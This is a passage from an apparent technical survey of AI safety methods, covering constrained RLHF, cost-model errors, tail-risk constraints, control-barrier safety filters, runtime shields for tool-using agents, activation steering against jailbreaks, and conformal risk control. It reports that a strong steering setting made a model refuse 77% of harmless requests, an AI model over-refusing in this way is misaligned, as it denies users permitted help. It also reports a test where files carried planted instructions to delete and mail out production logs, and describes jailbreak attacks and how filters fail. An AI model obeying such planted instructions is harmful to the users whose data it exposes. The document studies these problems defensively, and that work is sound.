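3. Add (average cost − budget) × step size to λ, but never let λ fall below zero.

The slope of D at λ is the budget minus the policy's expected cost, so step 3 moves downhill on D. The table shows the example starting from λ = 0, assuming step 1 finds the exact best policy each time.

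| Round | λ, step size 10 | C | λ, step size 60 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.2% | 0 | 10.2% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 2.2% | 4.90 | 0.0% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.1% | 3.70 | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 2.1% | 2.51 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 1.35 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 0.60 | 3.3% |
| 7 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 1.37 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 0.61 | 3.3% |

With the smaller step, λ approaches 0.86 from below, so every policy in the sequence breaks the limit, the first badly and the rest slightly. This doesn't matter much for a chatbot in a laboratory, but a robot that learns by acting commits these violations in the real world. With the larger step, the probability of C ends up alternating between 3.3% and 0.7%. The average over these rounds is 2%, as required, but the developer has to release one policy, which may break the limit.

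A smaller step removes the oscillation here. In practice the policy also lags behind λ, because the network takes only a few gradient steps before λ changes again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the danger with the simplest problem of this type, in which one player chooses x to maximise σxy and the other chooses y to minimise it. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), so they spiral outwards however small the step. With σ = 1 and α = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold after 1,000 steps. The KL penalty makes RLHF better behaved than this, but Li and colleagues note that standard guarantees still generally cover only the average over rounds.

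Their remedy is an "optimistic" update, which replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_t₋₁, an extrapolation from the last two gradients. They prove that the final policy then converges to the optimum at a geometric rate, given Slater's condition, bounded rewards and a base policy that gives every answer some probability. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

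### A cost model that misses half the harm

Everything so far assumes the cost function is correct. Suppose instead that the cost model detects only half the C answers. The base policy then gives detected C answers 0.5% of the time and undetected ones another 0.5%, but the constraint as written caps only the detected ones, at 2%.

| | Recognised C | Unrecognised C | All C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
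| Base policy | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.55 |
| Constrained, β = 0.5 | 2.0% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 0.49 |

The constraint holds exactly as written, but C occurs about 7% of the time, and the true reward is lower than before training. Because the measured cost is lower, the loop settles on a λ of 0.48 instead of 0.86. After training, the cost model also catches a smaller share of C answers, 28% compared with half for the base policy, because λ suppresses only the ones the model catches. Even a λ large enough to remove all of those would leave the C answers it misses at 5.4%.

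The cost function is therefore a second proxy, and optimisation exploits its errors just as it exploits errors in the reward. The constraint helps to the extent that the developer can recognise the harm more reliably than they can score answers overall.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied these methods to language models. Crowdworkers compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and separately labelled each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. A reward model was fitted to the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model to the harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons determine cost only up to a constant, so the researchers used the safe and unsafe labels to set the zero point so that a positive cost means an answer is harmful. Asking two separate questions also improved agreement between raters, from 62% for a single overall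 preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, adding prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers from the second round onwards. On the paper's evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points in human comparisons. Because every round also added new data, these gains cannot be credited to the Lagrange multiplier alone.

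A comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the effect of adapting λ. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adaptive λ in GPT-4's evaluations. In theory, if there is no duality gap, some fixed weight has the same optimum as the adaptive method, so the adaptive method's advantage probably came from the gaps between the tested weights or from the way λ changed during training.

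The cost model, fitted to data from all three rounds, correctly classified about 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. The example above shows why its errors matter more after training than their 14% share suggests. The human labels offer some protection because they do not depend on the cost model, but they cover only the evaluation prompts.

### Dual methods since Safe RLHF

Later work has tried to make the training cheaper or more stable. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the loop altogether. With a KL penalty, D has an explicit form,

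D(λ) = β log Z(λ) + λd

where Z(λ) is the average of exp[(r − λc)/β] over the base policy's answers. It is convex in λ, so a developer can sample from the base policy, find the λ that minimises D, and then train once. The estimate depends on how many harmful answers turn up in the sample. In the three-answer example, 1,000 samples contain ten C's on average. If they happened to contain five, the developer would choose a λ of about 0.51, and the trained policy would give C 3.9% of the time.

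*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to constraints. The formula for the best policy gives r − λc in terms of that policy. Once the developer has r, they can therefore train the policy on comparisons of harmfulness without a cost model. They get r from a model first trained on helpfulness with ordinary DPO. The method trains two models, whereas Safe RLHF trains three.

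They also bound how far the resulting policy can exceed the budget. One part of the bound shrinks like 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, and another shrinks as people label more answers for safety. The rest depends on coverage, as it does for reward models. The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the K rounds.

Starting from the same Alpaca-7B model, their method scored best of the methods compared on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety prompts, it came close to the best alternatives but did worse than the final Safe RLHF model, which needs much more memory to train. Most versions tested held λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the experiments were more a test of the loss function than of the constraint. A version that updated λ did better than the fixed version it started from. Li and colleagues tested their optimistic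 update on the same model and data. It achieved higher reward and better safety than the standard loop, but they deliberately chose step sizes that made the standard loop unstable. Both groups scored answers with Safe RLHF's published reward and cost models, so an error in those models could affect both training and evaluation.

Some methods avoid a moving multiplier. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses logarithmic barriers, which add a multiple of log(budget − cost) to the objective. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to the excess over the budget and its weight is greater than λ\*. In the three-answer example, a weight of 1 holds C at 2%, but it would fail if the reward model scored C at 3, because λ\* would then be 1.86. *Safe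 Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates answers, without changing its parameters.

### Average cost, tail cost and every answer

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint so that no answer to any prompt could have a positive cost. They then relaxed it to a limit on average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a condition on every possible answer. Most later methods do the same, which weakens the constraint considerably. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 9, the average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are harmful.

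A limit on the average over prompts can also be met when the harm is concentrated on a few kinds of prompt. A chatbot that gives C in answer to every question about medicines, and to no other question, meets a 2% cap if 2% of questions are about medicines. Training tends to produce this kind of concentration because the same λ applies to all prompts, so C stays most common where the reward model overvalues it most.

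Severity causes a further problem. Suppose a rude answer costs 1, a catastrophic one costs 1,000, and the budget is an average of 0.1.

| Policy | Average cost | Average over the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rude in 1 answer out of 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Catastrophic in 1 out of 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Catastrophic in 1 out of 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

All three policies are within budget. The last column shows the **conditional value at risk** (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share α of answers, here 1%. The lowest cost in that share is the value at risk. A limit of 2 on CVaR would exclude the second policy but allow the first and third. The third would pass because CVaR is itself an average, so a harm much rarer than α can barely raise it.

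A developer can train on CVaR because it equals the minimum over t of t + E[(c − t)₊]/α, where (x)₊ is x if positive and zero otherwise, and this is an ordinary expectation with one extra variable. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues applied CVaR to the reward in RLHF in 2024, maximising the average reward over the worst fraction α of answers. The main difficulty is sampling. A batch of 512 answers has a 95% chance of containing none of the second policy's catastrophes, in which case training has no examples of them to learn from.

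*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained policy's whole distribution of cost with the base policy's. The aim is **first-order stochastic dominance** in safety, which means that the trained policy's cost is no higher at any quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile. The algorithm adds up the improvements over all quantiles and requires the total to reach a target, κ. Developers can give the high quantiles more weight, and one choice of weights corresponds to CVaR.

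The constraint does not count quantiles that get worse. If every base answer has a cost of zero and κ is 10, a policy with a cost of −11 on 99% of answers and 1,000 on the rest satisfies the constraint, because the improvements total 10.9. Chittepu and colleagues prove that satisfying the constraint lowers the chosen risk measure by at least κ if no quantile gets worse. They say that cases where quantiles get worse typically disappear as training converges.

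They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using comparisons from the BeaverTails data set.

| Method | Share of answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| Before constrained training | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance, all quantiles equal | 92% |
| Dominance, exponential weights | 96% |
| Dominance, CVaR weights | 97% |

The CVaR version roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers compared with Safe RLHF, but was less helpful as scored by the reward model. As one would expect, its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's and its tail cost was lower. The version with exponential weights, which also emphasise the tail, was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

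The same cost model was used to train and evaluate these policies. The differences were smaller when an independent judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. The CVaR version's answer was less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 29% of prompts, more harmful on 25% and tied on the rest, a difference well within the variation between training runs. With exponential weights, the answer was less harmful on 28% and more harmful on 20%. Emphasising the tail may therefore help on unfamiliar prompts, but the evidence is weak. In separate work, the same group replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold at a stated level of confidence, which requires statistical tests on fresh data.

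None of these methods completely rules out a harmful answer. With a KL penalty and a finite λ, every answer the base policy can give keeps some probability. In the three-answer example, reducing C to one answer in 10,000 requires a λ of 3.5, and each further tenfold reduction requires raising λ by another 1.15. A cap of zero violates Slater's condition because no policy can bring C below zero, and no finite λ can meet this cap.

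Tasks with many steps have a similar problem. Suppose a robot arm incurs a cost of 1 whenever it moves too fast near a person, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 0.5 for the total discounted cost. A policy that breaks the speed limit once in every task, at the eighth step, has a discounted cost of 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, which is within budget. To enforce the speed limit at every step, the developer needs a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions while the arm is running.

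## Keeping a running system inside a safe set with control theory

Engineers use a **safety filter**, a program that checks each command before a running machine carries it out and changes any that would lead to an unsafe state. Control theory gives conditions under which the filter keeps the machine safe indefinitely, whatever controller produces the commands.

### States, inputs and forward invariance

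The **state** x of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the future inputs, determines what the system does next. For a cart on a track, these are its position and speed. The **input** u is whatever the controller can set, such as the force from a motor. The **dynamics** give the rate at which the state changes, often in the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is the motion without any input and g(x) determines the effect of the input. With **feedback**, u depends on the measured x.

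The designer describes safety with a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. The safe set is **forward invariant** if a system that starts in it stays in it from then on. Forward invariance is a stronger requirement than being safe now. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h has not crashed yet, but no control input can prevent the crash.

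### The barrier condition

A **control barrier function** is a function h for which, in every state, some permitted input satisfies

ḣ ≥ −αh

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α is a positive number, the decay rate. The system may approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, the filter takes the controller's proposed input and finds the closest permitted input that meets the condition. It minimises a squared distance under a linear constraint, which a computer can do very quickly.

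Forward invariance follows from the rate of change of e^(αt)h. This is e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), which the condition makes zero or positive. So h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), and if h starts positive it never reaches zero.

Suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall and the input is its approach speed v. Let h be the distance d to the wall, so ḣ = −v. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5d. If the controller always proposes 3 metres per second, the filter allows that speed until the robot is 6 metres from the wall, then limits it to 0.5d.

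| Distance (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Speed after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The filter changes nothing until the robot is 6 metres away. The proof does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller could be a neural network that nobody understands.

### What the filter needs

Most robots control their acceleration and cannot set their speed directly, so ḣ = −v does not contain the input, acceleration, and the filter cannot enforce the condition. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this problem and points to high-order barrier functions as a remedy. These apply the same condition to a second quantity, h₁ = ḣ + αh, whose rate of change contains the acceleration. Here h₁ is 0.5d − v. At 10 metres and 5 metres per second, h₁ is zero, so the robot must brake at 2.5 metres per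 second squared or more.

If the brakes can provide only 2 metres per second squared, no permitted command meets the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, and work out in which states of a linear system the filter has a solution. In this example, the designer could lower the decay rate to 0.4, which reduces the top speed allowed at 10 metres to 4 metres per second and the braking needed there to 1.6.

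The proof also assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the robot that directly controls its speed did so only once every three seconds, it could set off at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and hit the wall before the next update.

The model of the machine may also be slightly wrong. Suppose the robot sometimes moves 0.2 metres per second faster than commanded. The filter then guarantees only that ḋ ≥ −0.5d − 0.2, which allows d to fall towards −0.4, past the wall. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays inside a set somewhat larger than the safe set. The designer can allow for the error by placing the barrier 0.4 metres in front of the wall.

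### Lyapunov functions

Barrier functions are used to show that a system stays out of unsafe states, and a **Lyapunov function** can show that it also converges to a target state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every path the system can take. Suppose the robot should park 2 metres from the wall and its controller sets v = 0.3(d − 2). Then V = (d − 2)² falls at the rate 0.6V, so the robot converges on the target from either side.

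With the same disturbance of up to 0.2 metres per second, the robot ends up at most 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 metres from the target. A bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error, a property control theorists call input-to-state stability. A single filter can combine a barrier function and a Lyapunov function, so that the robot moves towards its target as far as safety allows.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

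No general method exists for finding a barrier function. **Hamilton-Jacobi reachability** computes the largest possible safe region directly, by finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. Let W(x) be the lowest value that h reaches from state x if the controller acts optimally. If W(x) is negative, the system will fail whatever the controller does.

For a robot that can brake at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is v²/4, so W = d − v²/4 when it is moving towards the wall. If the robot is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second, W is 3.75 and it can stop in time. At 7 metres per second from the same distance, W is −2.25 and a collision is certain. The barrier condition with a decay rate of 0.5 was stricter than safety required, because it had no solution in the first of these states even though the robot could have stopped with 3.75 metres to spare.

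Most systems have no such formula, so engineers divide the state space into a grid and work backwards in time. They start with W₀ = h and repeat

Wₖ₊₁(x) = min{h(x), max over u of Wₖ(next state)}

until the values settle. In continuous time this recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which gives the method its name.

The obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 values for each number in the state, each additional number multiplies the total number of grid points by 100. A system with two numbers has 10,000 grid points, and a drone described by three coordinates and three velocities has a trillion. The activations at one layer of Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, consist of 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Even with two values for each number, the grid for one token would have more than 10¹²³³ points.

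### Choosing a state for a language model

A physical robot comes with a fairly obvious state. Anyone who wants to apply these methods to a language model has to choose one.

| Application | State | Input | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot directed by a language model | Position and orientation | Speed and turning rate | No contact with obstacles |
| Agent that uses software tools | A few yes-or-no facts about its environment | The next tool call | No irreversible harmful call so far |
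| Chatbot, from outside | The text so far | The next token | Texts that a classifier scores as safe |
| Chatbot, from inside | Hidden activations | A change to the activations | Activations that a classifier scores as safe |

Text is generated one token at a time, so the barrier condition is applied at each step. The next value of the safety score h must be at least (1 − α) times the current one, with α between 0 and 1. If h is currently 0.8 and α is 0.3, the filter blocks any next token that would bring h below 0.56.

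### Robots that take orders from a language model

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model influences a physical control loop. Du and Chan favour using the model as a slow supervisor that sets targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven properties runs the machine. They can then treat the model's mistakes as disturbances. If the model's target for the parking robot is off by up to a metre, the robot parks up to a metre from the right place, but the filter still keeps it off the wall.

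Guarantees get weaker as the language model gets closer to the fast loop. A program that the model wrote in advance can be checked before use, but a model that outputs motor commands directly has almost no formal guarantees. Even for supervisors, Du and Chan present their stability argument as a template rather than a theorem, and they call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

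In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model of undisclosed size, drive a robot around obstacles. Their filter avoids the Hamilton-Jacobi grid by computing only where a particular plan could take the robot.

1. GPT-4o reads the robot's position, sensor data and goal, and proposes the next three to five movements.
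2. The filter computes a set that contains every position the robot could reach at each step, using 600 time steps of recorded motion and a bound on the noise.
3. If any of these sets touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan and checks it again.
4. If it finds no safe adjustment in time, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a full stop.

The robot starts with a safe plan, since it can stay still, and replaces it only with another safe plan, so by induction it stays safe however bad GPT-4o's suggestions are. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot senses them all instantly, and that the recorded data are good enough to bound how the robot's motion varies.

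Hafez and colleagues report that a small wheeled robot had no collisions in simulation and that a physical model car avoided obstacles on the way to its goal. For the simulated robot, each check took 0.04 to 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and the length of the plan. The robot could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, compared with 0.5 metres when using a filter that looked only one step ahead.

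### Certificates for agents that use tools

A software agent can take steps that may be impossible to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, bound the probability that an agent takes such a step during a task. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates, such as "the agent has write permission" or "a person has confirmed the change". Four predicates give only 16 states, so an exact backward calculation is easy. A filter, which they call a shield, lists the tool calls permitted in each state and always lets the agent halt and hand over to a person.

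The transition probabilities come from logs of earlier tasks. For each state and call, Baheri and Wei compute a set of probabilities that the data cannot rule out. The method is *distribution-free*, which means that it does not assume the probabilities follow any particular pattern. They then calculate

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted calls and plausible probabilities p of Σ p(s′)Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where V is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after a halt. The result bounds the risk over k steps for the worst agent the shield allows. A developer can therefore replace the language model without recomputing the certificate.

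Suppose a call can end safely or harmfully, harm never occurred in 1,000 logged uses, and the estimates for ten such pairs of state and call must all hold together with 95% confidence. The formula still allows a harm probability of about 5.5% per call, so an agent that made this call ten times could have up to a 43% chance of causing harm. If the logs contain too few uses of a call, the calculation allows any probability for each outcome the engineer has listed as possible. The shield can therefore block hazards that the logs have never recorded.

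Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system, using logs of 4,000 tasks by a careful scripted agent that never caused harm. One shield treated the logged frequencies as exact and certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent still caused harm every time. The robust shield stopped that adversary while forbidding only 4.2% of the combinations of state and call. They then put the scripted agent and three open models, each at two randomness settings, behind the same shield. The table gives results at the lower setting, as percentages of 150 tasks.

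| Agent | Harmful, no shield | Harmful, shield | Succeeded, no shield | Succeeded, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7 | 0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

None of the 1,050 shielded tasks ended in harm. In 39 of the 150 tasks, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the largest model caused harm in 31 of those 39 tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model tended to skip the confirmation step, but it did better with the shield because it went back and completed that step after its first attempt was blocked.

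The certificate depends on the Markov assumption that the predicates and the current call contain everything relevant to what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this assumption on their logs and found no violation, but when they removed the confirmation predicate, the test detected violations in four of the seven combinations it could check. The test cannot detect every kind of dependence on the past, so passing it does not prove the assumption. If the rest of the history can shift the transition probabilities by a total of 0.01, the bound for a ten-call task rises by up to five percentage points, which is the whole risk budget they used in the file system.

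### Steering hidden activations

For text there is no short list of facts to use as a state. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, use the model's activations at its twentieth layer and learn the safe set from examples. Their method, BarrierSteer, works as follows:

1. Run the model on answers labelled safe or unsafe and record the activations at every token. All tokens of an unsafe answer count as unsafe, including any harmless opening words.
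2. Train a small neural network b to be positive on the safe activations and negative on the unsafe ones.
3. While the model writes, treat the change in activations from one token to the next as motion. If b indicates a violation, make the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.

A developer can train a separate barrier for each kind of harm and combine them into

B = −(1/κ) log Σ exp(−κbₖ)

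where κ is a positive constant. B is never greater than the smallest bₖ, so keeping B above zero keeps all of them above zero. With 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, the rate of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9%.

In the main test, Tran and colleagues trained barriers on 320 harmful requests from the HarmBench data set and tested them on 80 others. The fixed attacks used nine published methods for getting around a model's safety training, which had also supplied the training data. The adaptive attack searched for prompts that would work against the defended model. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

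| Model | Fixed attacks succeeding, before → after | Adaptive attacks succeeding, before → after | GSM8K, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 25% → 13% |

BarrierSteer stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but an attacker who adapted to it still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. A much stronger setting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2 to 3%. At that setting the model refused 77% of a set of harmless requests, up from 28%, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

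The theorem behind BarrierSteer assumes that the activations move smoothly and that the filter controls them completely. Real activations can change a lot from one token to the next, which is like updating the robot's speed too rarely. If the activations are already outside the safe set, the strength setting used in the table also requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so halving it could take 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the learned barriers being correct, and that they apply to activations "rather than providing strict worst-case guarantees for generated text".

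A barrier also allows a system to come arbitrarily close to the edge. After ten seconds of filtered motion from 6 metres away, the robot would be 4 centimetres from the wall. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prevent this with a barrier Lyapunov function,

V = log[h/(h − ε)]

where h is now how far a toxicity score is below its limit and ε is the smallest permitted gap. V grows without bound as h falls towards ε. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.41 when h is 0.3 and 2.4 when h is 0.11. The filter changes the first token's representation so as to bring V back down whenever h falls below a target level.

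Singh and colleagues simulated the new filter on a toy transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. The new filter applied about 56 times as much correction as the ordinary one. Two runs violated the margin, probably because the simulation updated the filter at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. The theory leaves out separate layers and the random choice of tokens, and they make no claims about deployed language models.

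### Perrier's case for control theory

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research. Much current work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. Researchers also lack a common account of where each safety measure acts and how the measures interfere with one another. Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and model behaviour to social institutions. For each layer, researchers would specify the state, the measurements and the available controls.

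To illustrate, Perrier models training as a linear system. The state is the vector w of the model's weights, the training algorithm is the input, and a safety measure such as a toxicity score is

y = c·w + noise

with known coefficients c. Standard methods then give the best way to estimate w from y and keep y near a target. However, this controller relies on an estimated state, so its margin of error may be arbitrarily small. The equation also has no term for the prompt, although people who attack chatbots do so by choosing prompts.

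Perrier answers the objection that language models are too large and complex for control theory by arguing that stochastic and robust control were designed for uncertain systems, where even approximate models can give useful bounds. This is a good reply when the uncertainty is about a quantity in the model. An engineer who knows that the robot's speed may be off by 0.2 metres per second can move the barrier by 0.4 metres. But the engineer can't set such a margin for a quantity that the model leaves out.

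Let x be everything relevant to harm, including the text, its reader and the outside world, and let φ(x) be the state the filter uses. A forward invariance theorem guarantees that φ(x) stays inside a chosen set. This rules out harm only if every x with φ(x) in that set is harmless. If a harmful situation and a harmless one have the same φ(x), the filter must allow both or block both. The more doubtful cases it blocks, the closer it comes to the shield that always halts, which Baheri and Wei describe as safe and useless.

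For the robot and the wall, φ(x) includes the distance between them, which determines whether they collide. The file-system agent's predicates record whether it has deleted protected files, but not whether it has copied private data into an unprotected folder. The gap is wider for a chatbot. Someone could split a dangerous request across five conversations, each of which stays inside the safe set, and the same advice about doses may help one reader and injure another.

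The classifier may miss harm even when that harm depends only on the text, just as a cost model can miss it in training. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, a filter that recognises half of the harmful C answers and replaces them with refusals still leaves C at 5.1%.

Perrier's proposal therefore fits some layers of the stack much better than others. A filter can measure and control computing power, file permissions and spending limits, and a theorem about these quantities covers the harm it is meant to prevent. Researchers would need a state that captures the meaning and effects of text before a filter could do the same for them. Perrier lists "tractable but faithful" models of such semantic properties as future work.

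## Statistical tests that bound how often a system fails

People can often recognise a harmful chatbot answer when they read one, even though no short list of numbers describes whether text does harm. That is enough for a statistical test, in which a tester runs the system on a sample of prompts, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could be. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works.

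### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester rules out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and is close to 3/n because log 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials.

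In the three-answer example, the base policy gives the harmful answer, C, 1% of the time. It has a 4.9% chance of never giving C in 300 trials, so 300 trials without C only just rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence.

After 3,000 clean trials, the system could still fail once in 1,000 uses. At ten million uses a day, that is 10,000 failures a day. The tester would need 30 million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day. If the system fails once in the 3,000 trials, the bound on its failure rate rises from 0.10% to 0.16%. A developer who then fixes the fault needs 3,000 new clean trials to get back to 0.10%, because the developer used the old ones to make the repair.

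### Calibrating a threshold

Developers often want to adjust a system until its failure rate is below a target. **Conformal prediction** does this for systems that output a set of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses, by making the set large enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the idea to any bounded loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious.

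Suppose a chatbot answers only if its confidence score is at least λ, and otherwise declines. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or a refusal. The developer collects a **calibration set** of n prompts with known answers that played no part in training, and picks the lowest λ for which

(number of failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 prompts and a target of 5%, this allows at most 49 failures. Suppose the results are as follows.

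| Threshold λ | Wrong answers given | Prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 88 | 210 |
| 0.70 | 61 | 340 |
| 0.76 | 49 | 430 |
| 0.85 | 27 | 610 |

If every threshold below 0.76 gives at least 50 failures, the developer chooses 0.76. The next user's prompt then leads to a wrong answer with probability at most 5%.

The proof assumes that the 999 calibration prompts and the new one are **exchangeable**, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

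1. Let λ\* be the lowest threshold with at most 50 failures among all 1,000 prompts. The new prompt is equally likely to be any of them, so it fails at λ\* with probability at most 50/1,000.
2. The chosen threshold has at most 49 failures among the 999, and so at most 50 among the 1,000. It is therefore at least as high as λ\*.
3. Raising the threshold never creates a wrong answer, so the failure probability at the chosen threshold is also at most 5%.

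The result holds for any sample size, however good or bad the model is. But with fewer than 19 calibration prompts, even a run with no failures doesn't meet the 5% rule, and a target of one failure in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 prompts.

The 5% refers to all prompts, including those the chatbot declines. In the table, it answers 569 prompts and gets 49 wrong, an error rate of 8.6% among its answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is also an average over calibration sets. In this example, almost half of all calibration sets would give a threshold whose true failure rate exceeds 5%, usually by less than a percentage point.

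Step 3 fails if more caution can create errors. Suppose the chatbot rewrites a low-scoring answer instead of declining. A higher threshold may then replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that for such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The developer can restore the guarantee by assigning each calibration prompt the highest loss it incurs at λ or any stricter threshold, but this may make the system much too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition in step 3 with a weaker one, stability, which concerns how much the result depends on any single example. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid procedure of the basic type, still assuming exchangeability.

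### Testing several settings or several losses

A developer may want to keep wrong answers below 5% of prompts and refusals below 45%. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but increases refusals, so no direction is cautious for both. *Learn then Test* (2021) handles this by treating each setting as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
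2. For each setting and each loss, calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the true loss were at its limit.
3. Keep a setting only if all its p-values are small enough, allowing for the number of settings tested.
4. Choose any of the remaining settings, for example the one that declines least.

The guarantee is also stronger than one that holds only on average over calibration sets, where good sets can offset bad ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it limits the chance that the calibration data lead to a setting whose true loss is too high.

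This reduces usefulness somewhat. With 999 prompts, a 5% limit on wrong answers and 95% confidence, a single candidate setting may have at most 38 failures, compared with 49 before. If the developer tests ten settings and divides the 5% allowed chance of wrongly passing a setting equally between them, each may have at most 32. The developer can keep the limit at 38 by fixing the order of the settings in advance, testing them one by one and stopping at the first that fails its test. If no setting passes, the method returns none.

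### Factual claims and tail losses

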